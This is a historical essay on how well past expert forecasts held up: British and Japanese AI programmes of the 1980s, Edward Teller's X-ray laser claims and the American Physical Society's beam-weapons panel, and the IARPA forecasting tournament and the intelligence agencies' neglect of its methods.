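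DARPA published its plan for the Strategic Computing programme in October 1983, with a budget of $600 million for the first five years. It promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself across country, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles at sea. The more general aim was to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The Japanese project was one motive for the programme and helped DARPA sell it to Congress, but Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, already wanted a large push towards machine intelligence.

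After a British delegation came home worried from the Tokyo conference, the government asked John Alvey, a senior manager at British Telecom, to lead a committee that would recommend a response. The Alvey programme started in 1983 with £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. It paid companies and universities to work together on microchips, software engineering, the design of easy-to-use systems, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

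That last phrase meant AI, under a name not associated with Lighthill. In September 1982 the research council, by then renamed, held a meeting to plan a new effort in the area, and its findings became part of Alvey. The following month Needham, who had backed Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report on British AI that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Agar quotes a letter from that November in which Lighthill still maintained that the changes after his report had "greatly helped".

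It is hard to believe that AI's scientific prospects improved as much between 1973 and 1982 as the two verdicts implied. Computers were better and the first commercial expert systems had appeared, but the larger change was that a rival country, Japan, had announced its Fifth Generation plan.

### What the Japanese project delivered

The project ended in 1992 and cost a little over ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. ICOT had built parallel computers, the largest with several hundred processors, that could make more than 100 million logical inferences per second, which reached the low end of the original target. Its researchers had also written an operating system and a programming language for the machines, and one of their theorem provers settled some open questions in algebra at about this time.

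The Fifth Generation project did not produce machines that could converse and translate. It did not lead to a commercial product either, because ordinary workstations from American companies had become fast and cheap, and few customers wanted a special computer for logic programming. The ministry gave the software away to anyone who asked, including foreigners. *The New York Times* reported the project's closure under a headline about Japan's "lost generation".

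The programmes launched in response did little better on their AI goals. In 1987 DARPA's vehicle followed a test road at up to about 20 km/h, far short of the goal of scouting across country. That year Jacob Schwartz, the new head of the computing office, cut AI spending sharply, and the money moved towards faster computers. Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the DARPA programme's cost at about $1 billion over ten years. Alvey left closer links between British universities and companies but did not save the industry. In 1990 the Japanese firm Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

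ICOT missed its targets for reasons that had nothing to do with Washington, and American companies such as Intel and Microsoft dominated computing in the 1990s with personal computers, which were not the purpose of Strategic Computing. This weakens the argument Feigenbaum's defenders could make, that Japan failed to take the lead because America responded to his warning. Their argument raises the same difficulty as with Bush and the missile, where a forecast changed the events that would have tested it.

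### Scoring the two verdicts

Neither Lighthill nor Feigenbaum gave probabilities, so their forecasts have no Brier scores. The table rates the main claims separately on date, method and eventual possibility, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another.

| Forecast | Date | Method | Eventual possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill: no general system that learns from a large body of knowledge before 2000 | Right | Wrong to expect progress only from human knowledge of narrow subjects | He refused to look beyond 2000 |
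| Lighthill: reading handwriting is "completely out of reach" | Wrong by the 1990s, when machines read bank cheques | Wrong: the machines learned from examples | Wrong |
| Lighthill: poor prospects for useful general translation | Roughly right for 40 years | Right that it needs wide knowledge, wrong that this puts it out of reach | Wrong |
| Lighthill: AI will split into separate specialities by the late 1990s | Right | – | Reversed in the 2010s |
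| Fifth Generation planners: machines that converse, translate and reason by the early 1990s | Wrong by about 30 years | Wrong: logic programming was a dead end for this | Right |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: Japan may lead world computing by the late 1990s | Wrong | Wrong about which technology would decide it | Has not happened |
| Michie's poll, middle answer: adult human level in 50 years | Close | Not asked | Probably right |

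Lighthill was most accurate about timing. He was explicitly writing about the next 25 years, and the general-purpose machine did not arrive in that period. His bleakest specific claims did worse. Besides his claim about handwriting, he had written that learning to recognise words was feasible only for an exceedingly small vocabulary, such as the ten digits, but by 1997 an office worker could buy software that took dictation in continuous speech. He was only narrowly wrong about chess. He reported that masters easily beat the best programs, and McCarthy admitted to a £250 bet that they would improve by 1978, which he lost. In 1997, the last year of Lighthill's 25, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely in the way Lighthill had described, with human experts shaping how it judged positions and the machine supplying speed.

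Feigenbaum was most accurate about what AI could eventually do. Computers now hold conversations, translate and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, and governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national power. His 1983 advice was good for an official who could wait 40 years, but he was asking for money within months, citing a Japanese threat that did not exist in the form he described.

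Lighthill, the field's best-known pessimist, and Feigenbaum, its best-known salesman, agreed on method. Both had studied DENDRAL and concluded that a program does well when people put detailed knowledge of a subject into it. Lighthill inferred that general intelligence was remote, because nobody could write down enough knowledge, while Feigenbaum thought an industry could grow up around writing it down. The systems that eventually worked learned mostly from huge quantities of text, images and speech, on computers millions of times faster than those of 1973. McCarthy's emphasis on "fundamental discoveries" was a better guide than either view. Michie's poll could not have helped, because he had asked his 67 specialists when human-level AI would come but not how anyone would build it.

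## Edward Teller, the X-ray laser and the physicists' panel

In 1983, the physicist Edward Teller was urging the White House to back a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. Teller had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. In 1953, he and von Neumann had correctly predicted that a light hydrogen warhead was possible. In 1987, a panel of physicists reported on the whole class of beam weapons that included Teller's laser.

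In a laser, atoms that have absorbed energy release it together as a narrow beam. Livermore's X-ray laser would get its energy from a nuclear explosion. Radiation from the bomb would turn thin rods around it into hot gas, and each rod would send out a beam of X-rays just before the blast destroyed the device. If crews could point the rods at different missiles, one bomb might destroy many. The designers measured progress mainly by brightness, the power the beam delivers within a given angle. They called the first design Excalibur, and in 1984 they began work on a much brighter concept, Super-Excalibur. Air absorbs X-rays, so the weapon could hit only targets more than about 80 kilometres up.

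### Teller's route to Reagan

Teller first briefed Ronald Reagan in 1967, when the newly elected governor of California came to Livermore to hear how nuclear explosions might stop incoming missiles. In 1981 Teller joined a small White House group on missile defence, but he had no personal access to the new president. *Remembering Reagan and SDI* (Westwick, 2008) finds that this frustrated him until September 1982. In July 1982 he wrote to Reagan, calling his work the most important in strategic weapons since the hydrogen bomb and asking for another $55 million. They met on 14 September, and Reagan's *Diary Entry* for that day (Reagan, 1982) called the proposal "an exciting idea". Teller had much less contact with Reagan than Cherwell had with Churchill, whom he saw almost every day.

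On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked the country's scientists to find a way to destroy missiles before they reached American soil. The programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Teller's doing. Fallows's *Teller's War*, a review of the journalist William Broad's book of the same name, reports Broad's view that the programme owed its scale largely to Teller, or to Teller and Reagan together. Westwick's 2008 article in Physics Today says only that the July letter helped spark the president's interest. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* gives the decisive role to Robert McFarlane, a White House security official, and Admiral James Watkins, who put the case for defence to Reagan at a lunch with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 11 February 1983. Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for that day that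 a "super idea" had come out of the lunch. George Shultz, then secretary of state, insisted in a memoir reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that the vision was Reagan's own. He dated it to the 1967 briefing and to a 1979 visit to the underground command centre in Colorado, where a general told Reagan that the country could track a Soviet missile but not stop it. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* points to the growing military use of space in the 1970s.

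The timing suggests that the Joint Chiefs influenced the speech more than Teller did, since they had lunch with Reagan six weeks before it and Teller met him six months before it. The content of the programme also counts against Broad's view. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons, and his officials deliberately gave the bomb-powered laser only a minor role in SDI. Teller probably strengthened an interest that Reagan already had, but he did not get the programme he wanted.

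Memos in the Reagan Library's *Teller, Edward Meeting with Poindexter 11/29/1983* (1983) show that officials around the president knew Teller was not a neutral adviser. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, warned that Teller's commitment to X-ray lasers "tends to constrain his objectivity". He added that the Fletcher panel, a government study of missile-defence technology, supported research on the laser but, unlike Teller, did not consider it uniquely important. Ty Cobb of the National Security Council staff wrote that Teller had an "obsession" with the laser, but that officials should hear his arguments because his public backing for missile defence was essential, a reason unrelated to the accuracy of his forecasts.

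In June 1985, Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff about "rather startling claims" that Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé at Livermore, had made for the X-ray laser (Keyworth, *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*, 1985). Keyworth thought that the laser, if it did work, would be a powerful weapon for a surprise attack and so would make war more likely. Teller saw Reagan for about 15 minutes that afternoon.

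### The letters and the corrections

*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, gives the fullest account of what Teller told officials. The published version replaces classified dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so outsiders still cannot check some of the forecasts exactly.

On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. He later explained that, to a theoretical physicist, the scientific question was whether anyone could make an X-ray laser at all. In his view, the test had answered that question and the remaining work was engineering.

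Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear design at Livermore and was responsible for the laser programme, drafted a correction six days later. He wanted to change the wording to "solid qualitative agreement", meaning a looser match, and to tell Keyworth that the laser was not ready for engineering because the laboratory still had to do critical experiments before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible.

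Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He reasoned that Keyworth was a physicist who had heard briefings on the laser and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". This description of Keyworth was fair, since his November memo had already discounted Teller's enthusiasm. But Batzel's argument assumes that a reader who knows an adviser is optimistic can also work out how optimistic the adviser is, and on which points.

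Woodruff and Teller also disagreed less than the unsent letter suggests. On 13 January 1984 Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials a status report that described two of Teller's three results as "in excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions and only the third as qualitative. GAO found that people at the laboratory had no agreed numerical threshold for calling a match quantitative. The engineering question was clearer. George Miller, who later took over Woodruff's job, told GAO that the laser had not been ready in 1983 and was still not ready in 1988.

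A year later, Teller made much bolder claims. On 28 December 1984 he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and to McFarlane, by then national security adviser. He told Nitze that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles were launched into its field of view. He told McFarlane that Super-Excalibur might be achieved in principle within a few years, given moderate support and "considerable luck". Super-Excalibur was still mainly a set of calculations. Livermore had begun experiments on possible components but had not tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

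In a letter to Nitze that he drafted on 31 January 1985, Woodruff called the prospect of ever developing a weapon close to Teller's description "not impossible, but very unlikely." His forecast for the simpler Excalibur, like Eaker's 1947 missile forecast, was conditional. With current funding, he wrote, the laboratory would not reach the intended brightness that century. With about $150 million a year for several years, it could do so in the foreseeable future, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars.

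Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that nothing in Teller's letters broke the laws of physics, that they contained many qualifiers, and that a laboratory official should not ask an arms negotiator for money when the Department of Energy handled the budget. The last reason was sound, but Woodruff could have addressed it by cutting the sentences about funding. Batzel suggested that Woodruff make his case in person, so Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours on 7 February but left nothing in writing. He never wrote to McFarlane, since he assumed Batzel would object to that too.

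In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, on test results that the laboratory found to be wrong and corrected that summer. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) confirms that the scientists had measured the laser's power inaccurately, though nobody disputed that it had produced a beam. Woodruff resigned as head of the weapons programme in October 1985.

### What GAO found, and the complaint about it

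Woodruff filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, in April 1987. Later that year a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI gave his letter to reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*. Representative George Brown then asked GAO to investigate.

GAO found that Livermore's official channel, which included Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to, which complicates the view that one forecaster misled the government. In May 1984, for example, a programme plan written with two other laboratories also put Excalibur's brightness goal within the foreseeable future. GAO asked selected scientists who knew the programme whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate, and found no general agreement. Most of those with an opinion on Super-Excalibur thought that reaching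 its brightness within a few years was conceivable, or not impossible.

These findings support Teller less than they appear to. An event with a 1% chance is "conceivable", and Woodruff had also written that the weapon was not impossible. The laboratory's official statements began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal shortly after Teller's December 1984 letters, so the later ones may have followed his claims instead of confirming them. They also never gave a date for reaching that goal, and GAO did not check whether the official records supported the desk-sized module. Batzel had told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported the module claim, though he later added that none refuted it. Above all, GAO compared Teller's claims with the laboratory's official statements and did not try to establish whether either side was right.

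The Energy Department's own investigators reported that the officials Teller and Wood had briefed did not feel misled and saw the briefings as no different from those of other experts promoting "visionary" technology. That may be true of Keyworth, who had the training to discount the briefings. But officials who did not want to admit they had been misled would probably have said the same.

A week after GAO's report came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore, where he told reporters "I put my money on Dr. Teller" and said scientists should settle such disputes inside the laboratory. Woodruff replied in the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* that scientists had a responsibility to give technical assessments in their fields. Herrington's rule would have left Nitze with only one written forecast, as Batzel's decision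 had.

In 1989 Representative Pete Stark called GAO's report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked the agency to retract it. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, an activist history, says five of the eight scientists interviewed said GAO had misrepresented them. GAO refused. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, it answered that it had checked and had accurately reported what the scientists said at the time, though some might since have changed their minds. Even if GAO reported their views accurately, its sample was so small that a few changed minds could reverse the result.

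### The American Physical Society's panel

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, had meanwhile set up its own study because scientists disagreed widely about Reagan's speech. It appointed 15 people under Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories. Most were university physicists, but the group included Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and two scientists from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Two foundations paid most of the cost. The members heard classified briefings, and a review committee of six senior physicists read the report before the society published it in April 1987.

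The panel compared the best performance of each type of beam with what it would need to destroy a missile thousands of kilometres away. A laser that uses short-lived excited molecules called excimers, for example, had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules. The panel estimated that a ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules:

100,000,000 joules ÷ 10,000 joules = 10,000, or four orders of magnitude

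The table gives the gaps that Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis estimated in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Beam weapon | What researchers had achieved | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least a factor of 100 in power |
| Atomic iodine chemical laser | 5 kilowatts | At least a factor of 100,000 in power |
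| Excimer laser | Single pulses of about 10 kilojoules | At least a factor of 10,000 in pulse energy |
| Free-electron laser | Peak power of about 1 megawatt at a useful wavelength | A factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000 in peak power, and tests of several physical ideas |
| Neutral particle beam | Currents far below the required level at high energy | A factor of 100 in voltage and in running time |
| Bomb-powered X-ray laser | A demonstrated beam | Tests of many physical ideas before anyone could judge it as a weapon |

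The panel estimated that, even in the best of circumstances, it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" before anyone could make an informed decision about whether beam weapons would work and survive an attack. The full report said that nobody could foresee deploying a substantial beam component before 2000. Patel told reporters that the panel had not said whether missile defence would work, because its members did not know what the system would be or what "works" meant.

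The panel had the least to offer on the X-ray laser, the weapon Teller cared about. Its original plan excluded bomb-powered lasers because the subject was classified. A subcommittee did review them, but it gave no figure for how far their brightness fell short. It said that X-ray lasers, if they worked, would be a special threat to satellites, including the ones a missile defence would depend on.

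The report also shows how an expert panel can hide disagreement among its members. Avizonis told the Albuquerque Tribune that giving a figure such as ten years was a "tremendous" overgeneralisation, because some components might take longer and others much less time. He thought the report's most significant finding was that no basic science ruled the weapons out. Separate estimates from all 15 members would have shown whether others agreed with him.

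### The critics' list of errors

On 19 May 1987 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, told House Republicans that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration". Wood and Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, presented a list of errors. Their statement is in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a file compiled by the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran SDI. Physics Today (1987) reported the panel's replies.

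| Disputed quantity | Panel | Critics | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chemical laser so far | 200 kilowatts, 100 times too weak | Several megawatts, less than 10 times too weak | Over 1 megawatt, about 20 times too weak |
| Power needed by an excimer laser | 1,000 megawatts | 6 megawatts | The critics had used a formula meant for X-rays |
| Electricity for a particle-beam weapon | 1,000 megawatts | 30 megawatts | Different assumptions |
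| Electricity to keep a satellite running | 100 to 700 kilowatts | A few kilowatts for most, just over 10 for the largest | Different assumptions |

The error in the first row reportedly came from the SDI office. An early draft of the report gave the correct power for chemical lasers, but the office is said to have changed it during the classification review. After *Aviation Week* printed the correct figure, the office let the panel say that the lasers had exceeded 1 megawatt. The panel corrected a chapter but forgot the summary, which most reporters read. A panel member called this "an editorial boo-boo". The SDI office's adviser and scientists from two government laboratories were thus attacking the panel for a number that the office had put there.

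The critics had a better case on the particle beam. They multiplied a current of 0.1 amperes by 100 million volts to get a 10-megawatt beam, and assumed that each watt of beam would take three watts of electricity. The panel called for a few hundred million volts. At 300 million, the same arithmetic gives a 30-megawatt beam that takes 90 megawatts of electricity, still far below 1,000 megawatts.

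Wood and Canavan also pointed out that every error on their list made defence look harder than it was. If the panel had been careless but unbiased, some of its errors should have made defence look easier. But critics looking for reasons to reject a pessimistic report would also tend to find errors that made it too pessimistic. Canavan himself rejected the charge of bias, saying that "The fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math."

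None of the corrections changed the panel's main forecast. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Holmes (1987) said that SDI scientists had long expected some beam weapons to take at least ten years. Wood and Canavan likewise wrote that the decade-long timescale was no surprise.

The critics had a stronger case when they objected to the scope of the conclusions. The day after the report came out, the society's council urged the government not to commit itself early to deploying any part of SDI. But the panel had studied only beam weapons, not the interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, which the SDI office wanted to deploy first. The office also noted that the council had not consulted several panel members about its statement.

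### What happened to the beams

The X-ray laser never became a weapon. The Energy Department ended the programme in 1992, the year the United States stopped testing nuclear bombs. Woodruff correctly forecast that Excalibur would not reach its target brightness that century on existing funding. Nobody can score his forecast for a better-funded programme, or Teller's forecast, which assumed "moderate support", because those conditions were never met.

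Teller's letters are as hard to score as the "distinct possibility" that Tetlock complained about. If an official took "ready for engineering" to mean an 80% chance of a working weapon by 2000, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64. An official who noticed "potentially", "in principle" and "considerable luck" might have read the 1984 letters as a 10% chance, which gives a score of 0.01. Woodruff's "very unlikely" scores well on any sensible reading, since even a 20% chance gives 0.04.

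The panel's estimate was right, since nobody had the knowledge for an informed decision by 1997. It was also a safe estimate, because "a decade or more" sets no latest date. But in 1987 it contradicted more optimistic forecasts, which proved wrong. The SDI office thought the panel unduly pessimistic and expected to be able to decide on full-scale development in the 1990s, while Wood and Canavan saw a reasonable chance of an effective defence within the next decade.

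Events since then have mostly supported the panel on beams. In 2010 the Airborne Laser, a chemical laser of about a megawatt mounted in a Boeing 747, destroyed a ballistic missile in a test off California. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates had told Congress the year before that the aircraft would need a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful to fire from a useful distance, and the Pentagon cancelled it soon after the test. The interceptors that the panel left out did better, and the United States installed its first ones against long-range missiles in Alaska in 2004.

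As of 2026, no country is known to have deployed a beam weapon that can stop an intercontinental missile. At the end of 2025, Israel's army received its first Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts designed for the smaller task of destroying rockets, mortar shells and drones a few miles away. The panel had judged that a chemical laser in space would need at least 20 megawatts, 200 times as much. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, relies mainly on interceptors, with beam weapons as a supplement.

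## Forecasting tournaments and what intelligence agencies did with them

In the 1980s, while officials were reading Teller's letters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was asking experts for forecasts they could not reinterpret afterwards. American intelligence agencies later paid for tournaments based on the same idea. The tournaments' pooled forecasts were unusually accurate, but the agencies hardly used them.

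### Tetlock's study of expert judgment

Tetlock published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, after almost 20 years of collecting forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. Most questions offered three outcomes. In an example Collins gives in *Expert Political judgment*, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the expert rated each possibility from 0 to 10. Tetlock compared the ratings with what happened and with forecasts made by mechanical rules. One rule gave every outcome the same chance (the "chimp" of popular accounts), and others projected past frequencies forward.

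In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his main finding was that experts were overconfident. They struggled to beat even simple statistical models and did no better in their own fields than outside them. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports a mild negative correlation between experts' fame and their accuracy.

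Style of reasoning mattered more. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for experts who apply one big idea everywhere and "foxes" for those who know many things and distrust grand schemes. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

Yet Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years. Suppose ten startling events each have a 20% chance. A hedgehog who gives each of them 90% can expect two famous successes, and a Brier score of

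0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65

A fox who says 20% each time scores 0.16 but won't be remembered for any prediction. A government that picks its adviser because of a famous success will therefore tend to pick hedgehogs. Teller had been right about the light hydrogen warhead in 1953, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill without a count of the wrong ones.

People often overstate the book's findings by citing it as proof that experts do no better than chance. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity and offered no prize for accuracy, so he measured their ordinary performance, not their best. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result commentators seldom mention. The study included no skilled amateurs, so it cannot show that they beat specialists. Its questions concerned politics and economics,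 not technology.

### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find out how accurate forecasters could become. Five university-based teams competed. Each could recruit, train and combine forecasters in its own way, but had to submit a probability for every open question every day. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. One question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the following year.

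IARPA scored the teams with the original version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It attracted thousands of volunteers, who made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. The project averaged the answers of a control group of forecasters who worked alone and without training. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a margin over this group of 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. In a passage from his later book, reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*, Tetlock says IARPA dropped the other teams after two years because the project was so far ahead.

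Counted daily, the project's best forecasts were also on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of cases. This figure is less informative than the margin over the control group, though it sounds more impressive. Anyone can do well on that measure if most questions ask about changes that rarely happen.

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions, so it could estimate what each ingredient added. Tetlock and colleagues give these rough figures.

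| Ingredient | What the project did | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Found better forecasters and kept them | About 10% over other teams |
| Training | Taught people to start from past frequencies, average several estimates and watch for common biases | About 10% over no training |
| Working together | Put people in teams that shared information, or in prediction markets | About 10% over working alone |
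| Weighted averaging | Gave some forecasts more weight and made the result more extreme | About 35% over a plain average |

If each figure is a reduction in the error score, then training, teamwork and weighted averaging together leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.53 of the control group's score, an improvement of 47%. Recruitment is excluded because the control group came from the same volunteers. Selecting the best forecasters presumably accounts for much of the rest of the 60%.

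At the end of each year the project took its top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in elite teams. Some psychologists it consulted expected their performance to fall back towards the average, as it would have if they had merely been lucky, but it did not. In the second year, the averaged forecasts of five such teams of 12 beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year. The project has not separated all the possible reasons for the superforecasters' success. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that people might forecast better simply because someone had called them "super", and proposed to test that later.

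The skill was fairly stable among ordinary volunteers too. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. The more accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that how often people updated their forecasts was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy. The precision of superforecasters' numbers was also informative, since accuracy fell when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%.

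### How the weighted average worked

The method that contributed most also required the fewest resources, since it needed only a formula and a record of past scores. It turns each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, raises that to a power, and turns the result back into a probability. It gives more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records.

If three equally weighted forecasters give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The geometric mean of these odds, the cube root of their product, is 2.41, which converts back to a probability of about 71%. Raising 2.41 to the power of 2 gives odds of 5.8, or a pooled forecast of 85%. The power of 2 is illustrative; the project estimated its own from past data.

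A group can reasonably be surer than any of its members, because each person may hold different evidence. If three people have separate grounds for thinking an event likely, someone who knew all three grounds would be more confident than any of them. If they had all read the same newspaper article, pushing their combined forecast towards certainty would be a mistake. In the Teapot Committee's case, the formula would have counted von Neumann's opinion several times.

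Pushing a forecast toward certainty is also risky. Under the Brier score, moving from 70% to 85% improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 78% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The project could check this against hundreds of closed questions, but a panel whose forecasts have never been scored has no way to choose the power.

### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

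The best-known claim about the tournament, that superforecasters beat professional analysts with access to classified intelligence by about 30%, goes back to a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. He cited a participant in the project as saying that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts.

The comparison people usually cite is a 2015 paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and co-authors, which compared the project's volunteers with the agencies' own staff on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014 that both groups had answered. The staff traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, shows how much the result depends on how one pools the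 volunteers' forecasts.

| How the volunteers' forecasts were pooled | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Notably worse |
| The project's own prediction market | About the same |
| The project's best weighted average | 34.7% better |

The volunteers therefore won only with the help of the formula. When both sides used a market, people without clearances roughly matched people with them. That result is still remarkable, but it differs from the newspaper's claim.

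Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have confirmed that the winning pool mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers. They add that a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the same weighted average the following year, which indirectly supports the popular claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it had an interest in defending the stronger version, but it corrected its website. Its staff also noted that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure cannot have come from the finished study.

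Goldstein's team chose the best weighted average from about twenty methods after seeing the results, though they defended the choice by noting that several others came within 2% of it. The scoring may also have helped the volunteers a little. IARPA averaged each question's score over the days it was open, so if an event happened early, the few days before it counted heavily. A forecaster could therefore gain by overstating the chance of events that might happen at any moment. The project's volunteers earned their scores under this rule, while the two markets used a different one.

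The losing analysts were also not necessarily experts on what they were forecasting. In a reply to the review, a co-author of *Keeping Score*, a 2021 paper on forecasting in government, pointed out that the market let anyone trade on anything, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble.

In a 2018 study, Stastny and Lehner tested written reports, which are closer to what officials receive. They turned statements from 41 intelligence reports into 99 questions and put these on the agencies' prediction market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and judged what probability each one implied. The market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' by 42. The market had newer information, but that does not seem to explain the gap, which did not grow with the time since a report's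 publication and remained when the analysts allowed for recent events.

Much of the reports' error may have come from translating their wording into figures. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' figures for the same report differed by 50 points or more. Mellers and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he reportedly took to mean better odds.

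David Mandel, a psychologist who reanalysed the data, found a bigger problem. The five readers had written down their own forecasts before reading each report, and their interpretations of the reports were strongly related to those forecasts. The forecasts they made alone were about as accurate as the market's. On that evidence, the market was more accurate than vague prose, but not more accurate than one competent analyst who had to state a number.

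The market was not well calibrated on these questions either. Only four of the 15 events with market probabilities between 60% and 80% happened. Something in the reports' explanations helped readers even when the forecasts did not. On 37 occasions, a reader revised their estimate in the opposite direction from the report's conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those revisions made the reader more accurate.

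These studies show only that scored volunteers, pooled by a good formula, can beat a thinly traded prediction market of officials, and that access to secrets gave those officials no visible edge on questions that resolved within a few months. How a pool of generalists compares with a pool of real specialists is still mostly unknown. The 2022 review found only one unpublished study that tested this, and the generalists did about 3% better.

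### Two markets and who read them

Earlier, after the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had planned a Policy Analysis Market in which people could trade on events abroad. In July 2003 senators attacked it as a way of betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it a day after it became public. The market never opened, so its accuracy was never tested.

The agencies' internal market avoided that trouble. It opened in 2010 to people with security clearances and used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. One person interviewed for the paper estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times in total.

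No agency took lasting responsibility for the intelligence community's prediction market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, ran it for a while and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that their job was to develop methods, not to run them. Its funding ended in 2020. The agencies also made little use of the tournament's methods. They circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put its forecasts into a finished report.

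From 2013 to 2015, a separate IARPA programme, ForeST, gathered crowd forecasts about science and technology. It was the closest the agencies came to using these methods on the kind of question that Cherwell, Bush and Teller had answered.

### Five explanations for the neglect

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 current and former officials and analysts who knew the market or the tournament and grouped their answers under five explanations from earlier research.

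| Explanation | Interviewees who raised it | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office had the job of bringing in such tools, and analysts feared a written record of their errors |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% | The difference between 20% and 40% seldom settles a policy, and nobody senior asked for the numbers |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | One analyst had taken the market for a pastime of people without a real job |
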